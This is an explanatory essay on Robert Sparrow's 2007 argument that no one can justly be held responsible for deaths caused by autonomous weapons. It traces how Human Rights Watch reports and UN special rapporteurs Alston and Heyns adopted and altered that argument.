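# Robert Sparrow's responsibility argument in Human Rights Watch reports and UN debates on autonomous weapons

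## What did Sparrow argue in 2007?

Robert Sparrow is a philosopher at Monash University who works on the ethics of new technologies and co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he argued that it is unethical to send autonomous weapons to war because nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch credited Sparrow with the argument in its 2012 report "Losing Humanity", as Simpson and Müller noted in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015). Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur (an independent expert who reports to UN bodies on a human rights subject), raised the question of responsibility in 2013. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional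 Weapons (CCW).

In the interview *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, Sparrow (2010) recalled coming to the subject while writing about Sony's robot dog Aibo and noticing how much robotics research the military paid for. One motive for the paper was a philosophical interest in how moral responsibility relates to having a body, and another was a fear that military robots would blur responsibility for killing until nobody could answer for particular deaths. In Ethics & International Affairs' *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), Sparrow also remembered a promotional article titled "This bomb can think before it acts" and wondering in what sense that could be true.

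### The premise

The argument depends on Sparrow's premise (p. 67) that in a just war, someone must be able to bear responsibility for each death, especially civilian deaths. Sparrow means moral and legal responsibility, which takes more than having caused the death. The requirement belongs to jus in bello, the moral and legal principles that govern conduct within a war, and Sparrow suggests that those principles could not operate without it. For example, the rule that soldiers must distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets depends on our being able to say whose attack broke it. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, also contains this rule and a duty to avoid excessive civilian harm.

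Sparrow defends the premise in two ways. The first appeals to respect and draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" (1972). If nobody takes responsibility for killing our enemies, he argues, we treat them "like vermin", and we also fail their relatives, who are entitled to know who was responsible for the killing and the reasons for it. The second appeals to consequences. Courts cannot prosecute the people responsible for war crimes if they cannot identify them, and Sparrow expects this to have disastrous effects on how armies fight.

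Sparrow accepts that in some cases nobody may be to blame, so accidents do not refute his premise. He condemns a weapon only if its nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold individuals responsible for the casualties. His premise requires that an individual be responsible, and he does not discuss state responsibility, a state's liability under international law for its own wrongful acts, which might exist even where no individual is guilty.

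### The three candidates

On page 66, Sparrow describes an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. Neither a targeting error nor confused orders caused the attack. The machine may have judged that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, intended to frighten onlookers, or wanted revenge for robot comrades. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the machine does it.

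Sparrow says on pages 69 and 70 that the programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever deploys it anyway. More importantly, a machine that learns may act on its experience as much as on its original program, so its designers can't predict or control what it does. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

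Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. We treat artillery this way, because whoever orders a barrage accepts the risk that shells will land off target. Sparrow grants on page 70 that the analogy may be close enough if a weapon's autonomy amounts only to unpredictability. But Sparrow thinks it fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the attack without determining it. The more the machine makes the choice, the less fair it is to punish the officer. This argument depends heavily on what "choosing" means, and Sparrow admits on page 71 that the sense in which such a machine *could* attack the wrong target "must remain somewhat mysterious". Most of the later objections concern this point.

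Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be responsible because we cannot punish it (pp. 71–73). Punishment requires the offender to suffer, and it is hard to imagine a machine suffering. He considers docking a robot's wages, confining it, giving it electric shocks and destroying it. He says none of these is punishment unless the robot suffers in a way that could move us to sympathy, or to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. A robot that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and sending it into battle would defeat the purpose, since armies want robots so that fewer of their own soldiers die.

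### Child soldiers and the closing dilemma

Sparrow argues on pages 73 and 74 that a machine could be autonomous enough to excuse the officer but not autonomous enough to take the blame, and he compares this to the position of child soldiers. Children make real decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but they do not understand the moral dimensions of what they do, so it is not appropriate to punish them either. Sparrow expects robot weapons to enter this category between mere instruments and full moral agents, whose boundaries are unclear at both ends, and to stay there for the foreseeable future. In the 2010 interview, he stressed that the comparison applies only where one could plausibly say that the robot "itself" decided to kill, which excludes remotely piloted drones because the human operator does the killing.

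Simpson and Müller accept the middle region but dispute the example of child soldiers. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, and the lieutenants who armed abducted children are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. So is anyone who entrusts a dangerous tool to someone not competent to use it. This is a strong reason to hold a reckless commander responsible, but a weaker reason to blame one who deploys a weapon that has passed every reasonable test. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be blameworthy when an engineered system fails in conditions beyond those it was required to withstand.

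The paper ends on pages 74 and 75 with a dilemma. If nobody is held responsible for the deaths, the army wrongs its victims, but if the army holds the officer responsible, it risks punishing the officer for acts outside the officer's control. Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons is unfair to either the victims or the officer, and therefore unethical. The paper does not call for a treaty. By 2010 Sparrow favoured arms control for military robots, but his main reason was that they make wars easier to start and accidental wars more likely.

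### Which weapons the argument covers

Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than the title suggests. It concerns a future machine that acts for its own reasons, based on internal states that work like desires and beliefs and that it can revise through experience. Sparrow takes no position on whether anyone will build one. He also describes several systems of the time, including LOCAAS, a US Air Force munition under development that would search an area of 33 square miles for targets and choose between three warhead settings. But he writes on page 65 that "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, and he repeats the comparison for existing systems in his conclusion.

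Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, emphasize that Sparrow's argument covers only a narrow class of robots, those sophisticated enough to choose their own ends but not so sophisticated that they feel pleasure and pain. A weapon can therefore be autonomous in the usual sense, selecting and attacking targets unaided, without falling under the argument. They are not entirely consistent on this point. On page 65 they suggest that unpredictability alone raises difficult ethical questions, but on page 70 they treat a merely unpredictable weapon much like artillery.

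Requiring a human operator to approve each attack would also avoid the problem, but only in the "short-to-medium term". On pages 68 and 69 Sparrow predicts that air combat will leave people too little time to make decisions, and that enemies will attack the communication links that supervision depends on. He adds that once one country fields weapons that work without oversight, others will have a strong incentive to follow. Even a human who makes the final decision may rely on a computer. If software wrongly tells a pilot that an aircraft is hostile and the pilot shoots it down, Sparrow finds it unclear whether the pilot is responsible.

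### Matthias and the "responsibility gap"

Philosophers now usually call this problem a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The phrase comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Sparrow uses neither the phrase nor Matthias's name in his paper, including the notes. Campaigners often speak of an accountability gap, the legal counterpart, in which existing law offers no way to convict a person or hold one liable for an autonomous weapon's unlawful act.

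Matthias wrote mostly about civilian machines. In his examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and a robot pet teaches itself to gallop and injures a child. Both machines have changed their own behaviour since leaving the factory, and Matthias argues that neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control over that behaviour to be responsible for it. As Simpson and Müller point out, Matthias's responsibility gap arises wherever learning makes a machine unpredictable, whereas Sparrow's arises only when a machine is close to being an agent. Matthias thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic and that morality and law must adapt, while Sparrow thinks armies should not use autonomous weapons in war.

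Sparrow probably reached his argument independently of Matthias. His notes cite an April 2002 email from the colonel who managed the US Army's "robot army" project, and websites visited that August, two years before Matthias published. Recent papers nonetheless tend to merge the two arguments. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes Sparrow as having applied Matthias's argument to weapons, and *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes him as having extended it.

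### Three objections

Champagne and Tonkens accept nearly all of Sparrow's argument and deny only that he has considered everyone who could be held responsible. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a president or general would agree, as a condition of holding office, to take the blame or praise for whatever the robots do. This person's consent would replace the need for a causal link to a particular killing, much as a ship's captain accepts blame for the conduct of the officers under their command. Punishment would no longer be unfair, because the person volunteered for the role. Champagne and Tonkens add that the robots should not be deployed if nobody volunteers.

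The best reply draws on Sparrow's reasons for the premise. Bereaved relatives may ask why the killing happened as well as who was responsible, and a volunteer who accepts the punishment cannot explain a machine's decision. Champagne and Tonkens anticipate the objection that the link between the volunteer and the killing is ethically too thin, and respond that a person need not have caused the killing to be held responsible for it. That seems reasonable if the aim is to deter careless deployment, but it is harder to accept as the basis for a war crimes conviction, because the volunteer may have neither ordered nor expected the massacre.

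Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, thinks the argument rests on an incoherent picture of a machine that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. In his view, an autonomous weapon is either a social institution in physical form, which we should treat like any other collective action problem, or a genuine agent, which has responsibilities and also rights or interests. He sees no category in between to which Sparrow's argument could apply.

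But children do seem to be in between, as even Simpson and Müller grant. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich 2019) has a term for such cases, "merely minimal agents", which can form beliefs, decide and act but cannot be responsible for what they do. Some organisations may be agents of this kind. The possibility of such agents answers the charge of incoherence, but a defender of Sparrow would still have to show that an actual weapon will be one.

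Himmelreich nonetheless rejects Sparrow's conclusion by asking what a commander controls. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is some order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if the commander gave the order and would not occur otherwise. Suppose a commander tells a weapon to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets, and it bombs surrendering soldiers. The commander does not control whether these particular soldiers die, since in similar situations the weapon might have picked other targets or none, but does control whether the weapon is deployed, and therefore whether anyone faces the risk. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer is responsible despite not controlling which captive dies.

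This is the strongest of the three objections because it accepts Sparrow's view that responsibility requires control. However, Himmelreich has to deny that the commander is responsible for the particular bombing, whereas Sparrow's premise requires someone to be responsible for each death. Himmelreich replies that responsibility for taking the risk captures much of what we mean when we blame the killer for the captive's death. That is convincing for the killer, who intends a death and is certain to cause one, but an officer who sends a well-tested weapon on a lawful mission is in a different position. Himmelreich leaves open when such an officer would be blameworthy rather than merely obliged to explain the decision.

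*The Start Button Problem* (2025) similarly argues that we can blame the commander, who chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors. Sparrow had already accepted this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. The paper departs from him in also claiming that AI systems are not agents at all. If that is right, the artillery rule covers every autonomous weapon, leaving none to which Sparrow's argument applies.

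### Sparrow's later view

Sparrow has since qualified the argument. On page 95, *Robots and Respect* (2016) uses a less demanding definition of an autonomous weapon: it can identify possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight, and it is complex enough that, even when it functions perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. On page 108, Sparrow repeats that it may be problematic to hold the operators of such weapons responsible, this time using Matthias's phrase. But Sparrow calls the argument controversial and suspects that it depends on a richer idea of autonomy than the 2016 article assumes. Some weapons then in early development seemed likely to have "no agency whatsoever", in which case they arguably just transmit the commander's intentions.

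In the 2016 article, Sparrow therefore looks for an objection that would hold even if the commander does the killing. Like the 2007 premise, this objection starts from Nagel's view that even in war we must relate to the people we attack as persons. If the robot is the killer, that relationship is missing, because nobody decides whether the target should live or die. In the abstract of his manuscript of *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concedes that the strongest form of the argument depends on seeing the robot as the killer. If the commander is the killer and the robot only the means, a relationship exists, but Sparrow argues that it is disrespectful. He compares it to mutilating a corpse, which causes the dead no suffering and is wrong because of what it expresses. Convention partly determines what counts as disrespect, and Sparrow points to widespread public revulsion at the idea of robots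 that kill.

On this basis Sparrow defends a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons as *mala in se*, or evils in themselves. The new argument applies to weapons that the 2007 paper did not cover, and it does not depend on a responsibility gap. Sparrow acknowledges that its reliance on convention makes the case weaker than critics of the weapons might like. In a note to the article, he accepts that the objection will eventually lapse if the campaign for a ban fails and people grow used to robots that kill.

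## How did Human Rights Watch use the argument?

Human Rights Watch had been using Sparrow's argument for several years before he qualified it in 2016. In November 2012, it published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which was also its partner on the later reports. In *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), Human Rights Watch calls *Losing Humanity* the first major civil society report on fully autonomous weapons.

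### Four pages on accountability

In Chapter VI of *Losing Humanity* (pages 42 to 45), eight footnotes cite "Killer Robots" (169, 170, 173, 174, 175, 178, 181 and 182). Human Rights Watch relies on Sparrow for the premise that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, and for the difficulty of blaming the commander or the programmer. It also cites Sparrow on manufacturers who disclose a weapon's risks, on punishing a robot and on child soldiers. These points cover nearly every step of the 2007 argument.

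Human Rights Watch credits the phrase "responsibility gap" to Matthias, however, and so joins Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines to Sparrow's narrower one.

Sparrow considers whether the programmer, then the commanding officer, then the machine could be held responsible. Human Rights Watch starts with the commander, moves on to the programmer and the manufacturer, and ends with the robot. Sparrow mentions manufacturers only in passing, but Human Rights Watch considers them separately and discusses product liability, the civil law on harm caused by defective products.

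It also discusses criminal intent and command responsibility, the rule that makes a commander criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Sparrow does not analyze any of this law.

Human Rights Watch also gives different reasons for caring about responsibility. Sparrow appealed first to respect for the people we kill, whereas Human Rights Watch defends accountability as a way to deter future crimes and give victims retribution. It then argues that states should ban the weapons by treaty, a conclusion Sparrow had not drawn in his paper.

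Accountability was a small part of the case for that ban. In its press release for *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch (2012) first warned that the weapons would endanger civilians because they lack the human qualities that restrain killing. It then raised the obstacles to holding anyone accountable, introducing them with "in addition". When Human Rights Watch later summarised the case against the weapons, it cited pages 30 to 45 of the report, and the accountability chapter fills only the last four of those sixteen pages.

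The question of who is responsible plays a much larger role in Sparrow's argument than in Human Rights Watch's. On page 66 of "Killer Robots", he calls it arguably prior to the other ethical questions about autonomous weapons, because if nobody can justly be held responsible for what the weapons do, using them is wrong and the other questions need not arise. Human Rights Watch treats the accountability problem as one of several objections, and could still call for a ban without it.

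### Personal links

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, did a technical review of *Losing Humanity*. He was also active in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scientists and philosophers that Sparrow co-founded. According to the political science blog Duck of Minerva, the committee proposed a norm against autonomous weapons at a meeting in Berlin in 2010, and in April 2012 the British organisation Article 36 became the first NGO to suggest an outright ban.

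Sharkey may therefore have helped bring Sparrow's work to Human Rights Watch's attention. But anyone researching the subject in 2012 could have found a published paper called "Killer Robots" on their own, and the eight footnotes are much better evidence of influence than a shared membership. The idea of a ban was also already circulating, and Human Rights Watch did not need Sparrow's paper to arrive at it.

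### The lawyers' objections

Lawyers soon opposed the proposed ban. In 2013, Michael Schmitt published a reply to critics of autonomous weapons, and Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that a ban would not work but that the laws of war could. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) discusses both papers on page 10. It quotes Schmitt's remark that "[n]ot every battlespace contains civilians", which implies that commanders could use the weapons lawfully in some places. It also cites Anderson and Waxman's proposal that states gradually develop shared expectations about proper conduct, whether or not these become binding rules.

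Human Rights Watch replies that armies would not keep the weapons to such places. Before the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, defenders of those weapons often said that a force could lawfully fire them at an isolated military target in a desert, yet even generally responsible armies used them widely in populated areas. The comparison supports the claim that limits on use tend to erode, but it does not show that anyone would escape responsibility for breaking them, since an officer who knowingly sent a weapon into a forbidden area would be easy to blame.

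Supporters of the weapons also argue that courts could convict a programmer or operator who intended a crime. Human Rights Watch agrees, and devotes most of *Mind the Gap* to cases in which nobody intended one. Common Dreams (2015) reported that the 38-page study came out the week before a UN meeting on lethal weapons.

### From moral blame to criminal intent

*Mind the Gap* cites Sparrow once, in note 45, for the claim that a machine could not experience suffering or learn from punishment. Human Rights Watch presents this claim as the last of three reasons why a robot could not be guilty. The other two are that a robot could not have the mental state that a crime requires, and that international courts try only "natural persons", meaning human beings. Note 45 also cites the philosopher Heather Roff, who was one of the report's two external reviewers.

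Human Rights Watch differs from Sparrow on machines' mental states more than their shared conclusion suggests. Sparrow imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, whereas Human Rights Watch describes a robot with no intentions. The robot can therefore carry out the physical part of a war crime, such as attacking civilians, but never the mental part.

Human Rights Watch then considers the person who deployed the robot. That person would be directly responsible only if they meant to commit a crime, for example by sending the robot to kill civilians. Human Rights Watch argues that this would be true whether we think of the robot as a soldier under command or as a weapon in an operator's hands.

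Sparrow's case against blaming the officer works only if the machine is more than a weapon. Human Rights Watch does not need this assumption because its argument depends on what criminal law requires of the human. Its argument therefore avoids Robillard's objection that Sparrow's account of the machine is incoherent, and it also covers weapons that are merely unpredictable, which Sparrow had set aside.

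The same reasoning, however, applies to ordinary weapons. If a shell goes astray through no fault of the crew, nobody has committed a war crime, and few people would want to ban artillery for that reason. Human Rights Watch can answer that until now a human being has always chosen the targets, so there has always been someone to prosecute if the choice was criminal. When an autonomous weapon makes the choice, there is no such person. This is the best part of Human Rights Watch's case and is close to Sparrow's original idea, though it does not cite Sparrow for it.

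Himmelreich would reply that the commander still controls the decision to deploy the weapon. Human Rights Watch accepts this, but says the commander's criminal liability would then depend on whether deploying it amounted to an intention to attack indiscriminately. A commander who took a careless risk might deserve blame without meeting that test. This gap is in criminal law, and states could narrow it by making reckless deployment a crime. *Mind the Gap* does not examine that option, and the new legal regimes it discusses are schemes for compensating victims.

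### Four obstacles to command responsibility

Command responsibility does not require the commander to have intended the crime, so it might seem to solve the problem. On pages 21 to 24, Human Rights Watch describes four obstacles:

- **An underlying crime.** A commander answers only for a subordinate's crime, and a robot that lacks intentions cannot commit one.
- **Knowledge.** The commander must have known of the crime or had information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Before a robot's first unlawful attack there may be no such information.
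- **Prevention or punishment.** Punishing a robot is pointless, and a commander may be unable to stop one that acts faster than people can or has lost its communications link.
- **Effective control.** The commander must have the actual ability to prevent or punish the crime. Formal authority over the weapon is not enough.

The requirement of effective control largely repeats the difficulty about prevention and punishment. The lack of an underlying crime would be enough on its own to rule out command responsibility, but only if a court treated the robot as a subordinate. If the court treated it as a weapon, command responsibility for the robot's acts would not arise, and prosecutors would again have to prove the operator's intent.

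The knowledge requirement should become less of an obstacle to holding commanders liable as experience with the robots grows. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put commanders on notice about that robot alone or about every robot of the same make, model or programming. It leaves the question open, but a court would have good reason to find that the notice covers every such robot, because machines running the same software are likely to share its faults in a way that soldiers in the same unit do not. Commanders would then be most likely to escape liability for the first incidents. Human Rights Watch worries about this early period, when a robot might commit repeated unlawful acts before any human had a duty to stop it.

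In 2015, Human Rights Watch echoes Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. It places autonomous weapons in an "ambiguous and troubling position" because they make their own decisions about using force, as soldiers do, but lack human judgment, compassion and intentions. It had cited Sparrow on child soldiers in 2012, but here it makes the point without the comparison or the citation.

### Suing the army or the manufacturer

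The chapter on civil law (pages 26 to 36) goes furthest beyond what Sparrow wrote. Human Rights Watch concentrates on the United States, which has a reputation for favoring plaintiffs, and reasons that victims who could not win there would be unlikely to win elsewhere.

The US government is immune from suits over combat, acts in foreign countries, and policy decisions, which would probably include its choice of weapons. Military contractors share much of this protection. If the government approved precise specifications and the weapon met them, the manufacturer is immune unless it hid a known danger from the government. Sparrow similarly remarked that it would be fair for responsibility to pass to the buyer when a manufacturer discloses a weapon's limitations, but Human Rights Watch is describing what US courts do.

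Even without immunity, victims would struggle to win a product liability case. To show a manufacturing defect, they would have to prove that the weapon had departed from its design. Civilian deaths alone would not prove this, because international humanitarian law permits some incidental deaths in attacks on military targets. The weapon might also have worked as designed in a situation that its programmers had not foreseen.

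To show a design defect, victims could argue that the weapon was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, but US courts have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for that test. Victims could instead argue that the weapon's risks outweighed its benefits, but they would need expensive experts and a safer weapon to compare it with, which may not exist for a new kind of weapon.

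Much of this chapter describes a problem that already exists with conventional weapons. One of its main examples is Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner that the human crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down. US courts barred the passengers' heirs from suing the government and also protected the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon. Banning autonomous weapons would leave this immunity in place for conventional ones. The section on product liability makes a stronger case, because the difficulty it describes arises from complex software and unpredictable machines.

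Human Rights Watch also considers paying victims without requiring proof of fault, as the United States does for people injured by vaccines. It accepts that this would help victims but argues that it would not be accountability, because nobody would have to admit a wrong or suffer for it. Sparrow's premise supports the same conclusion, since relatives who receive a payment still may not learn who was responsible for a death or why it happened.

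### What Human Rights Watch concedes about states

On page 13, Human Rights Watch concedes that it would be relatively easy to assign state responsibility to the country that used the weapon, and adds that this may lead the state to change its conduct. This is a large concession, because it means that a state could still be held responsible for an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon. The responsibility gap that Human Rights Watch describes concerns individuals and companies.

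Human Rights Watch gives two reasons why state responsibility is not enough. First, the Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute the individuals who commit war crimes, and compensation between governments would not fulfil that duty. Second, punishing particular offenders helps to prevent collective blame. Human Rights Watch quotes Antonio Cassese, a former judge at the Yugoslavia tribunal, on how trials after the Second World War established that not all Germans were responsible for the Holocaust. Holding only the state responsible does not separate the guilty from everyone else in this way.

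The point about collective blame is sound for massacres that people planned. It is weaker when a machine malfunctions and no individual is guilty, because punishing someone anyway would not separate the guilty from the innocent. The duty to prosecute also applies only to crimes, and Human Rights Watch has itself argued that a robot's unlawful act may not be a crime. In such a case, state responsibility might be the most that anyone can fairly demand. Sparrow's premise rules this out because it requires a responsible individual even for lawful killings. Human Rights Watch is concerned with unlawful harm, so it has a narrower requirement to defend.

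### Sparrow in the later reports

By 2014, Human Rights Watch was also presenting accountability as a human right. In a report that year, it argued that autonomous weapons threatened victims' right to a remedy, as well as the right to life and the principle of dignity. The report's summary makes Sparrow's point that machines cannot be punished because they cannot suffer, but it does not name him.

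Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) returns to this approach and covers six rights and principles, ending with the right to a remedy. It mostly repeats the 2015 arguments in shorter form. It reduces the four obstacles to command responsibility to two: the difficulty of knowing in advance what the weapon will do, and the difficulty of preventing or punishing what it does. The new element is its emphasis on "black box" systems. The report argues that if operators cannot find out how a system based on deep learning reaches its decisions, they will struggle to predict or prevent its mistakes.

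This report does name Sparrow, in the chapter on remedies, as the source of the comparison between programmers and parents. It misquotes him slightly, changing "responsible" to "accountable" and "once" to "after" in his remark on page 70 about holding parents responsible for their children's actions once the children have left their care. The error hardly affects the meaning, although it replaces Sparrow's moral term with the one that campaigners prefer.

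More importantly, Human Rights Watch uses the comparison for a different purpose. Sparrow used it to show that a machine's autonomy breaks the link between its makers and its actions. Human Rights Watch uses it to make the more practical point that programmers and manufacturers would have limited control over the harm and that holding them liable would often be unfair. It adds that operators might use the weapons more readily in dangerous situations if they expected the makers to take the blame. It quotes the special rapporteur Christof Heyns, not Sparrow, for the ethical conclusion that it is wrong to use a weapon for which nobody can be responsible.

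Human Rights Watch has also changed what it wants from a treaty. In 2015 it called for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons. By 2025 it wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and to regulate the rest so that humans stay in control. Operators would have to understand how a weapon works and be able to intervene, and the rules would limit where and for how long it could operate. Such rules could narrow the accountability gap by keeping someone in a position to foresee and stop an attack. Sparrow had expected armies to face pressure to give up such control. A binding treaty is one way to resist that pressure, provided the main military powers join it.

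Bonnie Docherty, who wrote the 2015 and 2025 reports, also delivered Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) on 1 September. The statement welcomed a draft text that combines prohibitions and regulations and emphasises the role of humans in the use of force.

Three months earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had dealt with systems that recommend targets to human decision-makers, not autonomous weapons. It calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions and warns that people tend to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong. The warning recalls Sparrow's case of the pilot misled by software, but Human Rights Watch is mainly concerned with whether people in the pilot's position can still exercise the judgment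 that the law requires of them. The report also asks states to acknowledge the new accountability difficulties that arise from the design of these systems, the way armies license them and the role of private companies. This general concern about accountability is very different from Sparrow's argument.

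## How did UN special rapporteurs use it?

Philip Alston raised the question of responsibility at the UN in August 2010, more than two years before Human Rights Watch took it up in "Losing Humanity". He did so in his final report to the General Assembly as special rapporteur on unlawful killings, *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010). He complained that human rights organisations had almost entirely ignored armed robots and that only some "military lawyers, philosophers, ethicists and roboticists" had begun to examine them. Sparrow was one of the philosophers he meant.

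### Alston's footnotes

Alston cites two works by Sparrow, the 2011 book chapter "Robotic Weapons and the Future of War" and a 2009 magazine article, but not "Killer Robots". He lists both in note 33, with other early writing on the subject, and again in note 68, as further reading on all the concerns he is about to discuss. In note 73 he cites only the chapter, to support the view that programmers may be unable to reproduce the values that people bring to applying the law.

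*Predators or Plowshares?* (Sparrow 2009) calls for arms control mainly on the grounds that robotic weapons make war more likely. Governments may fight more readily if they expect few casualties of their own. Unmanned aircraft and submarines could also wait for long periods just outside a rival's territory, leaving the rival very little time to work out whether an attack had begun. Sparrow proposes limiting the weapons' range and the length of their missions and, more tentatively, looking for a way to resist the drive towards autonomous weapons. He mentions responsibility in one sentence, on page 27, and says he has no space to discuss it. The article is therefore more relevant to Alston's paragraph 44, on the danger that robotic armies will make it easier to enter a war.

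Alston discusses responsibility in paragraphs 33 to 36, beginning with remotely controlled weapons. A human decides to fire them, so it is generally easy to determine who is responsible. He expects this to become harder as automation increases, and asks whether the programmer, the officials who approved the program, the commander or a soldier who chose not to intervene would be responsible for an unlawful killing. He also asks whether it could ever be appropriate to hold no individual accountable for unlawful deaths, but does not answer. Sparrow's answer in 2007 was that armies should not use a weapon that typically leaves no individual accountable for such deaths.

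In paragraph 35 Alston reports that some people consider full autonomy unethical "because no human would clearly be responsible". This is very close to Sparrow's conclusion, but Alston names nobody and adds no footnote. The word "clearly" makes the claim weaker than Sparrow's, since it may be unclear who is responsible even when somebody is. Alston then sets out the opposing view of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who thinks robots without fear or anger could make better ethical decisions than soldiers do. Alston cites Sparrow's chapter in the reply to Arkin.

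Alston therefore knew Sparrow's work and reported an argument like Sparrow's, but did not credit him. He may have taken it from any of several writers cited in his notes.

Alston's other worry about accountability is more practical. Some unmanned systems kept no record of what they did, so a soldier could blame the machine and investigators would struggle to prove otherwise. In that case somebody may well be responsible, but the evidence is missing. Alston recommended recording equipment and an expert group, including philosophers, to consider whether lethal force should ever be fully automated. He did not propose a moratorium or a ban.

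### Heyns and the problem of many hands

Christof Heyns succeeded Alston and devoted most of his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) to what he called "lethal autonomous robotics". By then he could draw on the Human Rights Watch report "Losing Humanity" as well as on Sparrow. In paragraph 75 he argues that the promise of accountability deters crimes, so civilians are less safe without it, and in note 56 he cites pages 42 to 45 of "Losing Humanity". Those pages rely heavily on "Killer Robots", so Heyns also encountered Sparrow's argument indirectly.

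Sparrow's argument could also have reached the rapporteurs through personal contacts. Sarah Knuckey, of New York University School of Law, helped Alston with research and later prepared background materials for Heyns, which may be why both men cite Sparrow's chapter. Wareham (2013), in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, says that Heyns consulted members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots while writing his report. Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign, and its members included the committee that Sparrow co-founded.

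Sparrow's argument, however, concerns a weapon that acts for its own reasons, whereas Heyns says in paragraph 43 that the autonomy of the robots he discusses is nothing like free will or moral agency, and that sentient robots are not in prospect. He agrees with Sparrow that a robot cannot be responsible, but only because it has no moral agency, and he does not discuss punishment or suffering.

Heyns instead sees a "potential accountability gap or vacuum" because so many people are involved at so many levels. Paragraph 77 lists programmers, those who build or sell the hardware, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon and political leaders. He doubts that commanders would understand the programming well enough to deserve criminal liability, or that any one person would understand how all the components interact. Victims could sue the makers, but they would usually have to do so in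 a foreign country and often couldn't afford it.

The gap Heyns describes should be easier to close than Sparrow's, because when many people contribute to a decision, a government can decide beforehand which of them will answer for it. If the machine made the decision, naming someone in advance would not give that person any more control over it. Heyns's explanation also fits some existing weapons, since large teams build guided missiles and several levels of command may approve a strike. Autonomous weapons still differ from these because none of the people involved chooses the target.

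### Whose sentence is it?

The clearest trace of Sparrow is in paragraph 80. Heyns writes that if "the nature of a weapon renders responsibility for its consequences impossible", we should regard using it as both unethical and unlawful. Sparrow's sentence on page 67 of "Killer Robots" has the same structure. He also begins with the nature of a weapon, and he reaches the same ethical verdict, rejecting one that makes it "typically impossible to identify or hold individuals responsible for the casualties". Heyns cites "Killer Robots" in note 61, without a page number.

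The same note cites page 114 of a chapter by Gianmarco Veruggio and Keith Abney in the collection *Robot Ethics*. The page number is almost certainly wrong, because their chapter is the epilogue, the last of 22 chapters in the table of contents on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2011). Page 114 is in chapter 7, *Killing Made Easy* (Sharkey, 2012), in a passage describing American drones. Three pages later, Sharkey argues that nobody can punish an inanimate object, that it would be very difficult to allocate responsibility among the humans, and that the laws of war depend on being able to allocate it. This is a short version of Sparrow's argument, but Sharkey cites his own earlier work for it.

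Heyns's wording is much closer to Sparrow's than to Sharkey's. Heyns may have taken it from Veruggio and Abney, if they paraphrased Sparrow. But he cites "Killer Robots" in the same note, and the resemblance is close enough to conclude that his sentence derives from page 67 of that paper.

Heyns made several changes to it, and they affect what the sentence rules out:

- **"Typically" is gone.** Sparrow rejects a weapon if responsibility usually fails, whereas Heyns requires it to be impossible. A weapon for which courts could sometimes convict somebody might pass Heyns's test and fail Sparrow's.
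- **"Individuals" is gone.** Sparrow's premise requires a responsible person. Heyns's wording leaves room for a state to bear the responsibility instead, and in the next paragraph he suggests relying more on states.
- **"Unlawful" is new.** Sparrow appeals on that page to a moral requirement of just war. Heyns extends the verdict to law and calls such a weapon "abhorrent", although he cites no treaty that prohibits weapons on this ground.

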